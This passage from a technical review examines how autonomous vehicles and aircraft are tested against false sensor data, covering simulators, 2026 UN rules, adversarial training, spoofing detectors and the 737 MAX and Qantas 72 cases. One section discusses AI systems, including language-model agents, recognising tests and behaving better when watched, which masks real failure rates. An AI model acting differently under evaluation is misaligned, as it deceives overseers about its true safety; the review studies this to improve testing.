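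Mixed reality can also insert a phantom into real sensor data. For each pixel of the depth image, the software keeps the nearer of the real and virtual distances, so a virtual box hides the wall behind it, and a real chair in front still hides the box. This avoids one of the inconsistencies that reveal a crude phantom. The same rule can't remove a real object such as a van, because the tester would have to fill in whatever lies behind it.

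The depth sensor had a range of only five metres, and the obstacles stood still. At highway speed, tyre grip and braking distance would probably matter more than they did indoors. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out more generally in their review that a physical test on a scaled-down car does not by itself show that the result carries over to a full-size one.

### Physical checks of simulated deceptions

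Neither of those comparisons was designed around attacks or sensor faults. For deceptive inputs, the physical evidence in earlier sections consists mostly of single examples, such as the sound that crashed a drone and the projected pattern that triggered emergency braking in a driving test. These examples show that some simulated failures also happen in the real world. But researchers who physically test only the attacks that worked in simulation can find false alarms, not the failures that the simulation missed. To find those, they would also have to test some attacks that failed in simulation.

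A tester can avoid part of the problem by measuring the deception in the real world and simulating the rest. Wang and colleagues did this with their printed stop signs, so the quality of the simulated images made no difference, but they still had to assume how the misses were spread over time.

Realistic images from simulators that rebuild or generate scenes can create more trust than the evidence supports. For example, NVIDIA compared its learned simulator with its reconstruction software without any real driving, and the two simulators could share the same errors. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* said that even 3D Gaussian splatting, the usual reconstruction technique, has difficulty with physical materials, reflections and objects that change shape. These are serious weaknesses when testing glare or mirrored images.

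A direct check would be fairly simple. Engineers could record a street, reconstruct it in simulation, and add a digital copy of a printed patch. They could then put the real patch in the street, drive the real car past it, and compare the car's decisions in the two settings. Repeating this with patches that have no effect in the simulator would also test whether the simulator misses real failures.

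Such work needs people who test both in simulation and in the real world. In the 2025 survey by Liao and colleagues, industry practitioners leaned towards real-world tests and academic researchers towards simulators. Closing the gap between simulation and real-world testing was one of the seven main needs the survey identified. The survey is only a rough guide, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and by emailing contributors to related software projects. The 5,200 emails brought 206 responses, many of them incomplete.

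### The 2026 rules on simulated evidence

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to use it. A country that cannot adopt it must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for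 a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the Regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

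Both texts require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft Global Technical Regulation, reports that manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The draft set no numerical performance requirements, so it did not specify what minimum share of simulated failures must also occur on a track.

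Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives the most detailed account of failures. Foretellix sells software for meeting the rules it describes, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding, but it quotes Regulation No. 185 paragraph by paragraph. A manufacturer must describe how it finds test scenarios and show that they cover "the appropriate nominal, critical, and failure situations". Foretellix says a failure situation is one in which a fault, such as a broken sensor or computer, compromises the system's ability to drive. Some scenarios must require the car to begin a fallback response, such as a safe stop. Assessors then check whether the simulated, track and road tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case.

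None of the provisions Foretellix quotes explicitly requires tests with false sensor data, though several give a manufacturer reasons to run them. A frozen camera would count as a failure situation, and a van with a cyclist's photograph on its doors is arguably a foreseeable one. Attacks are more likely to fall under the separate cybersecurity requirement that Inside Global Tech mentions. A manufacturer could try to cover sensor failures by only disconnecting a sensor, but this would be a far weaker test because a car can detect missing data much more easily than data that are plausible but wrong.

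The choice seems to be largely up to the manufacturer and the authority that reviews its safety case. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers both failure situations and simulator credibility, and such guidance could set clearer expectations for deceptive inputs.

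### A standard for judging simulators

A simulator is credible if documented evidence shows that it is accurate enough for the claim based on it. In 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for assessing credibility. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the method covers a simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the results to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but the standard doesn't replace the Regulation's requirements.

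A simulator may reproduce normal braking well but simulate a cracked lens poorly. The learned simulators from XPeng and NVIDIA, for example, trained on little footage from faulty cameras, so evidence that they handle ordinary driving would not make them credible for testing camera defects. A tester would need to compare images of a simulated defect with images of a real one, and ideally compare the car's decisions in both cases too.

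The standard may also need updating for newer simulators. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looked forward to seeing it develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

### Systems that react to the test itself

A system under test may respond to simulator artifacts instead of the situation the tester wants to examine. A driving model might brake because a reconstructed street contains a floating shape, or because the edge of an inserted car is slightly too sharp. This can happen even if the model has no concept of being tested.

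A tester can check whether a model is reacting to the way the software draws objects by making an edit that should not change the model's driving. Before adding a phantom car to recorded footage, for example, the tester can replace a real car with a rendered copy in the same position. If the planned path changes, the model is reacting to the rendering. If the path stays the same, and the model brakes only when the phantom appears in an empty lane, the phantom's presence is the more likely cause of the braking.

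An agent built on a language model could also infer that it is in a test, perhaps because the street is unnaturally clean or because one unlikely event follows another. Some language models have written that they suspected a test during alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example when it has an opportunity to break rules. These evaluations are not sensor tests, so they don't show how often a driving model would suspect a test. Even when a model considers that it may be in a test, this doesn't prove that it acted differently as a result.

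If a system did act differently, the effect on test results could be large. Let *r* be the share of tests that the system recognises, *a* its failure rate in those tests, and *b* its failure rate when it suspects nothing. The tester observes a failure rate of

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

Suppose the system recognises 90% of tests as tests and fails in 0.1% of those, but fails in 5% of situations it takes to be real. The tester would observe a failure rate of about 0.6%, while the rate on the road would be 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

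Mixed reality should make a test harder to recognize, because most of the system's input is real. If a model writes out its reasoning, the tester can compare runs in which the reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though the model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them. A search for deceptions that ignores probability can produce a chain of errors that would almost never occur on a road, which could itself reveal the test. Likely errors scattered among many uneventful drives would be harder to recognize as a test.

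## Retraining and protecting systems with the failures found

Once engineers trust a simulated failure, they can repair the part that caused it, retrain the system on similar cases, or add a check that limits the harm on the road. A direct repair suits a modular system, but it can make another failure worse. Suppose a car hits a stopped van because its tracker deletes an object after six missed frames. If engineers raise the limit to 40 frames, the tracker keeps the van through a 1.5-second gap in detection, but it also keeps a phantom object for four seconds after its last detection.

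An end-to-end model has no such setting, so engineers have to change how they train it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to do well on average. Adversarial training adjusts it to do well on the worst input within limits that the engineers choose. Let *θ* be the model's adjustable numbers, *x* a correct input, *δ* a change to that input, Δ the set of allowed changes, and *L* a loss that is larger when the car drives worse. Adversarial training looks for the *θ* that minimises the average, over all *x*, of

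max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*), where *δ* is in Δ.

In each round, the software first searches for the most harmful *δ*, much as a tester would, and then adjusts *θ* to reduce the harm.

The choice of Δ largely determines the result of training. In the earlier van example, the van is 40 metres ahead and the car brakes at 6 m/s². Suppose training can change only the car's speed. If Δ contains misses of up to 1.5 seconds, the car can approach at up to about 53 km/h and still stop in time. The limit falls to 37 km/h for misses of up to three seconds, and to 14 km/h for misses of up to ten. A car trained against implausibly long misses would drive very slowly on every street where a van might be standing.

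### Training against an opponent that keeps learning

In closed-loop adversarial training, a second program, the adversary, produces new hard cases as the driving model improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. An inner loop updates the adversary against the current driving model, and an outer loop then holds the adversary fixed and trains the driving model against it.

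An adversary rewarded only for crashes tends to produce cases that no car could survive. If a van appears ten metres in front of a car travelling at 54 km/h, the car will hit it whether it brakes or accelerates. Both actions receive about the same penalty, so the driving model can't learn which is better and mainly learns to drive more slowly everywhere. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, therefore trained their adversary to prefer cases that a rule-based expert driver could survive. This cut the share of unsolvable cases from about 4% to 0.13%.

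The model trained with the original adversary crashed in 16.0% of normal test scenarios. The model trained with the solvable cases crashed in 14.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The rate fell to 11.8% when the researchers also chose training cases that the current model would probably fail. The expert driver knew the exact future positions of all other vehicles, so some of the "solvable" cases may be impossible for a car that has to predict them.

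That adversary changed the traffic, while the one in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) falsifies what the driving model perceives. The simulated car turns left at an intersection using 26 numbers that describe its own motion and the six nearest vehicles. The adversary can alter these numbers in at most five steps of a run, so it has to learn when a false value does the most harm. The table compares the model trained against this adversary with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

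| Largest change to each number | Collisions, PPO | Collisions, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 38.7% |

The protection weakened sharply at the largest changes. Adversarial training also reduced the car's average speed from 12.97 m/s to 10.98 m/s when nobody was attacking it. Lower speed probably explains some of the benefit, but not all of it. At the 0.07 limit, another model in the study averaged almost the same speed as the adversarially trained one and crashed in 61.3% of runs.

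### VILTA and the cost to ordinary driving

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the adversary. Gemini receives a top-down picture of the traffic in the CARLA simulator and edits the planned path of the vehicle nearest the car being trained, for example making it cut in or brake suddenly. Other software smooths the path so that a real vehicle could follow it. The car's sensor data stay correct, so VILTA trains the driving model for dangerous traffic, not for deceptive inputs.

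The researchers trained in one CARLA town and tested in three. They compared VILTA with CAT, which takes its hard cases from a motion-prediction model, and with VLM-RL, which has no adversary. The figures below are averages over the three towns.

| Method | Crash rate, hard traffic | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Collisions per km, ordinary traffic | Speed, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
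| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% | 6.0 | 22.9 km/h |
| CAT | 57% | 29% | 1.6 | 22.3 km/h |
| VILTA | 34% | 21% | 4.8 | 21.7 km/h |

VILTA had the lowest crash rate in both kinds of traffic. In ordinary traffic, it drove 5.1% more slowly than VLM-RL and had about three times as many collisions per kilometre as CAT. Nearly all of the difference from CAT comes from one town, where the two methods had the same crash rate but VILTA had 11 collisions per kilometre and CAT had 0.75. VILTA may have crashed soon after starting there, which would make its collisions per kilometre very high.

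The results in hard traffic also favour VILTA because its own editor controlled the dangerous vehicles in the test. Of the three models, only VILTA's had trained against this kind of opponent.

Training on a higher proportion of hard cases did not make the model safer. The model crashed in 50% of hard tests in the training town when trained with one hard case for every two ordinary ones, compared with 30% when trained with one for every eight. Its crash rate in ordinary traffic was also slightly lower with the smaller proportion, at 23% compared with 27%. Each figure averages only three training runs.

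### Reinforcement learning and damaged images

Developers often train a driving VLA first to imitate recorded human driving, then with reinforcement learning that rewards good results in simulation. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark of ten families of driving VLA, measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's tolerance of damaged camera images. It scored planned paths from 0 to 100 on NAVSIM. Each arrow in the table runs from the score or loss before reinforcement learning to the one after it.

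| Model | Score, clean images | Points lost to blur and darkness | Points lost to motion blur, compression and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.4 → 90.7 | 2.02 → 1.94 | 1.90 → 1.95 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.0 → 90.5 | 2.49 → 1.44 | 3.39 → 2.18 |
| NoRD | 76.6 → 85.8 | 1.27 → 1.87 | 0.30 → 0.77 |
| Model already trained on blur and darkness | 86.8 → 91.1 | 0.38 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 1.07 |

Reinforcement learning improved every model on clean images, but only Qwen-Drive became clearly more tolerant of damaged ones. For the model in the last row, adding blurred and darkened images to the imitation stage had cut the loss from 2.20 points to 0.38 without lowering the clean score. Reinforcement learning on clean images then undid about a quarter of that gain. On blurred images, the model kept trying to make progress and left smaller safety margins. Engineers who fix a weakness and then continue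 training therefore need to repeat the original test.

A small loss can also mean that the model hardly uses its camera. To check this, Fu and colleagues replaced every image with plain grey and measured how much the score fell. The score fell more after reinforcement learning in all seven pairs of models they compared, so these models had come to depend more on the camera. NoRD's losses before reinforcement learning were small partly because it made little use of the camera.

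These differences do not show how many crashes the training would prevent, because they are averages over thousands of mostly easy scenes and other traffic does not react in NAVSIM.

### Comparing sensors on the road

Retraining can't cover every deception, so cars also need checks that work while they drive. The simplest check compares two sources that should agree. The 2025 study *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* compares satellite positions with readings from the car's motion sensors, and sets the alarm threshold at the largest disagreement seen in normal driving. That keeps false alarms low, but an attacker can stay just below the threshold. If normal disagreement reaches two metres, a false shift of 1.9 metres raises no alarm and could still put the car across a lane line.

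*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) adds camera images to the comparison. Its two models caught every attack that made a stationary car seem to move. Of 60 "overshoot" attacks on a moving car, one model caught 53 and the other caught 56.

All such checks assume that an attacker can't falsify both sources at the same time, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated matching false data in a camera and a LiDAR and deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of attempts.

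### Removing implausible data

Another kind of check tests whether the data are physically possible. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a flat roadside mirror reflects a LiDAR's beams onto a real object. The LiDAR calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so it places a phantom copy of the object behind the mirror. Comparing pulses would not expose the phantom, because every echo comes from the LiDAR's own laser.

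MirrorGuard looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors. An opaque board blocks the view of anything behind it, so points that appear beyond the board must be reflections. They should also be dim, because the light loses energy at the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects 80% of the light each time, only 64% remains. After confirming the reflections over several scans, MirrorGuard deletes the points before any other software receives them.

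On recordings of real mirror attacks, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million genuine points. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, an unprotected car stopped for the phantom, and a following car hit it from behind. With MirrorGuard, the car did not stop in any run of the same attack. MirrorGuard did delete roughly 2,000 genuine points from the recordings, which is harmless if they are scattered over walls and roads, but not if many of them belong to one distant pedestrian.

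Processing each scan takes 59 milliseconds, during which a car at 54 km/h travels about 90 centimetres. Li and colleagues warn that a safety check can make a correct decision useless by delaying it.

### Why rare false alarms can stop a car often

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests attacks on cars that share perception data. The attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's own lane, causing needless braking on nine of 12 clear roads. The paper's detector, PoseGuard, flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, because a detector that constantly raised the alarm would get the same result.

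Even a low rate adds up. If a detector wrongly raises the alarm with probability *f* in each frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent frames is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose the detector's false-alarm rate per frame, *f*, is 0.1% and it checks ten frames a second. A one-minute drive has 600 frames and a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, and a one-hour drive would have 36 on average. The car would be unusable if it stopped each time. *f* would have to be about one in 36 million to limit false stops to one in 1,000 hours.

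Published detectors can raise many false alarms. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) reports a detection rate above 99.5% with a false-alarm rate below 5%. At 10 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would produce 1,800 false alarms in an hour of driving.

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping. If false alarms are independent, requiring three in a row cuts the 1,800 to about four false stops an hour. But if low sun causes them, one false alarm makes the next more likely. If each false alarm has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next frame, the same overall rate of false alarms would produce about 146 false stops an hour.

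### Slowing down when perception is unreliable

A car can respond to doubtful data without deciding whether it is under attack. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested two such responses in simulation, using simple controllers for emergency braking and keeping a safe distance.

Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an object to persist for three frames before the car braked hard cut false braking by 63.7%. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames also delays braking for real objects by 0.2 seconds. With that delay, perception in the van example could miss the van for at most 1.22 seconds instead of 1.42.

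Hiding real vehicles was more dangerous. When the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs, partly because the controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one. A persistence rule alone could make this worse. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut the collision rate to 9.4%.

Slowing down gives the perception system more time, but if the car always stops when its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by making them disagree. Engineers therefore have to test this fallback with traffic behind the car and with a deception that continues after the car has stopped.

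### Known deceptions and excessive caution

A retrained system may have learned to handle only the deceptions in its training data. Retraining on Fu and colleagues' blurred and darkened images also helped against motion blur, which resembles ordinary blur, but did almost nothing against compression or noise. To detect such gaps, testers have to leave whole types of deception out of training and test on those, because testing on new blurred images would mostly show that the model had learned to handle blur.

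Training on too many attacks can also make normal driving worse. Wei and colleagues trained a variant of their model under constant attack, and it crashed more often than the main model even when tested without attacks, apparently because its training included too little undisturbed traffic.

Deceptions held back from retraining don't change, but a real attacker can study the defence. A stricter test lets the adversary search again for failures in the new system. In the ship simulations described earlier, a changed avoidance program looked much safer until the search was trained against it too. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their perfect detection results assume attackers don't know about the detector. Bouferroum and colleagues consider an attacker who knows every setting of MirrorGuard, but exclude curved and moving mirrors.

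The opposite problem is a car that passes because it brakes for everything. Wei and colleagues' main model had fewer collisions under constant attack than the variant trained for such attacks, but it also completed fewer turns, so more of its runs must have ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn.

Testers can detect such caution by measuring speed, completed journeys and needless stops in ordinary traffic. They can also pair each dangerous case with a harmless one that looks similar. A car that stops for a pedestrian hidden by glare should drive on through the same glare when the road is empty. Both cases need to be absent from the training data, or the model may have memorised the right answers.

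## False sensor data in aircraft certification tests

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show the authorities what happens when its sensors give false readings. Engineers can't test every possible false reading. One simulator Airbus used to develop the A330 had several hundred inputs, and each could be wrong in many ways and at any moment. Engineers therefore start with the harm a false reading could do and work back to the readings worth testing.

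This method failed in two well-documented cases, the Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72. Both involved the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

### How engineers choose which false readings to test

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau examined the use of false sensor data in certification tests after false readings made a Qantas A330 pitch down suddenly in 2008. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), covers both the accident and the development of the aircraft's flight control system.

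Engineers begin by listing failure conditions, which are harmful effects on the aircraft or one of its systems, such as a total loss of wheel braking. They classify each condition by severity, and its class limits how often it may occur. The table shows the classes that the ATSB describes for the A330, which European authorities first certified in 1993.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
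|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, or deaths | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death of a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, higher crew workload, or injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Above 10⁻⁵ |

Safety analysts then look for the causes of each failure condition in two ways. In a fault tree, they reason backwards from the failure condition to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects of each failure. A false reading gets attention if either analysis links it to a serious failure condition.

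The class of a failure condition also affects the design. Suppose a sensor unit sends a plausible but false value once in 100,000 flight hours. A function that relies on this unit alone receives false values at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, which just meets the limit for a major failure condition but is 100 times too high for a hazardous one. If the function fails only when two such units are wrong in the same hour, and their errors are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is low enough even for a catastrophic condition. Under US guidance, no single failure should have a catastrophic result either, and European authorities followed the same principle.

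These calculations work for hardware but not for software, because nobody can count the errors that remain in a program. Standards instead require more rigorous development as the possible harm increases. DO-178B, a software standard from December 1992, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure to E for software with no effect on safety. It calls for tests with abnormal inputs and for developers to determine how incoming data could fail, but it doesn't specify which kinds of failure to consider.

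Airbus tested the A330's flight controls in several stages. Before building the computers, engineers simulated the complete flight control system, including its sensors, and could inject chosen values into the simulation. They later fed simulated inputs to the real computers on test benches. They also used an "iron bird", a rig with the aircraft's systems installed and powered, which they sometimes connected to a flight simulator. Finally, test aircraft recorded more than 10,000 flight control parameters.

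### The 737 MAX simulator tests

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

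The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing used an engineering flight simulator to assess the risk of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. The simulator moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the control column become heavier and notice the nose drop.

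Boeing tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movement without simulating a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots got none of the reading's other effects. In a real failure, the stick shaker would vibrate the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts would show that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the response to the movement whatever its cause. One test could then represent every cause, much as deleting a van from an object list can represent fog, a broken sensor or an attack. But the test left out the other warnings pilots would have to deal with, which depend on the cause.

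Boeing classed unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". It repeated the pilot evaluation after it decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, and kept the same class. The assessment relied on several assumptions about pilots, all consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
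- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately use the trim to relieve any heavy force on the column.
- If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim.

Three flights then tested these assumptions. On each, the left angle-of-attack sensor read far higher than the right, and the crew faced the stick shaker and both disagreement alerts as well as the nose-down movements.

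| Flight | Sensor difference | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, then switched off the electric trim | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few fully | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the electric trim while the aircraft was still nose-heavy, then apparently switched it back on | 157 deaths |

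The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely switched the electric trim back on once, and the problem returned almost immediately. The same aircraft, with the same 20° error, landed safely on one flight and crashed on the next, so a single successful simulator session would have been weak evidence of how other crews would respond.

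The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It did not claim that a test with those alerts would have changed the hazard classification, and test pilots who expected a failure might have coped with the extra alerts too. But if they had struggled and Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic hazard would have prohibited a function that one bad sensor could trigger.

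In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It said makers of other US-certified airliners should do the same, and that the FAA should alert foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable ways to check assumptions about pilots, and then write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require their installation.

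### Tests and rule changes before the 737 MAX returned

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. Its November 2020 review identified seven safety problems and set out the conditions for the return to service (FAA, 2020). Boeing changed MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. This is enough for MCAS because it can safely stay inactive when the sensors disagree.

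The FAA also began requiring the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, even if the pilots are slow to carry out the emergency procedure. A wider review had found another, extremely rare computer fault that pilots still had to respond to in time, so Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops wrong stabiliser commands.

The FAA spent about 50 hours on its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of company tests. These totals don't measure how many kinds of false reading the tests covered. The review evaluated the crew alerts and the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the original MCAS tests had left out.

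Airlines also had to physically test the sensors on every aircraft before it flew again, because a repair had left the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft miscalibrated and nobody had noticed. They had to hold each sensor's vane at a known angle with a special fixture and check that the reading matched.

The FAA made these changes mandatory for the 737 MAX through an airworthiness directive. In December 2020, Congress changed the general law with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, directing the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes, using realistic pilot response times. In 2024, the FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments for airliners.

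### The spikes that passed the filter on Qantas Flight 72

The A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors and software designed to reject false readings from any one of them. This design would have handled a large, steady error like the one on the Lion Air aircraft. On 7 October 2008, a unit that processes sensor data on Qantas Flight 72 began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

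The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change. They also compared all three sensors 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value, two things happened at once:

- The computers ignored the current readings from sensors 1 and 2 and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted more than one second, the computers rejected the unit that supplied the reading for the rest of the flight.

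After the 1.2 seconds, the computers took one new average without limiting how much it could change or checking whether one sensor had suddenly deviated from the others. By then, they would already have excluded a sensor with a lasting fault, and a single short spike would have ended. But two short spikes could get through if the second was present when the computers took the new average. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with the following sequence.

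| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike begins | 2.3°, from memory |
| Less than 1 s | Spike ends, too soon for rejection | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |

The limit on rapid change, which should have softened a spike, instead kept the false angle in use after the spike ended. At 26°, the computers applied two corrections for an excessive angle of attack, which together moved the elevators (the control surfaces that raise or lower the nose) by 10°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

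Airbus had added the 1.2-second memory to fix another problem. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3, which sit close together on the right side, both temporarily gave wrong readings. The original software then rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus redesigned the software and repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of them revealed the new weakness.

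The assessment had considered the right hazard, a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, which Airbus classed as hazardous. But it identified only one cause, false data from two units at once, with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Airbus had considered steady errors and spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight, and the unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure.

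Testers could easily have found the weakness by trying repeated spikes. Suppose a tester injects two spikes of 0.4 seconds each and starts the second at a random time in the ten seconds after the first begins. The second spike is present 1.2 seconds after the first begins in 4% of runs, so 73 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Tests with only one spike per run would never find the weakness. Airbus told the ATSB that it could not practically test every combination of inputs to such a complex system. That is true, but testing this combination required adding only one more spike.

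The ATSB found that the accident fitted the "hazardous" class and that its frequency was acceptable for that class. It was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per billion hours to one per five million hours, so the record can't show whether the true rate was below the limit of one per ten million hours. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of one per billion hours. It later redesigned the software so that the same sequence could not cause another pitch-down.

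### How regulators propose to approve learned components

An engineer can follow a 1.2-second delay through the A330's software step by step. A neural network has no such steps, so it is harder to work out which false readings could cause harm. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measuring how much of the software the tests have run doesn't help either, because a single test case can run an entire network.

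The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules before it approves many applications. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not published its responses as of September, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA's technical guidance is further ahead, with a June 2026 draft (EASA, 2026) that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present.

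Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications through special conditions based on this guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept only components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

The FAA works from individual projects. One of the first involves a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot makes the decision, so the network only had to meet level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the existing rules. The FAA plans to start with fixed models that don't learn in flight and to allow more critical uses as it gains experience.

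The general safety rules already require manufacturers to analyse malfunctions in the systems that supply a learned component's data, so manufacturers have to consider false inputs. EASA's guidance also asks for evidence that the component tolerates noise and small changes in its input, and that it behaves acceptably in adverse or unusual situations. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". But these requirements let the manufacturer choose which false readings to test. A manufacturer could test noise and the single spikes that Airbus considered without testing two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

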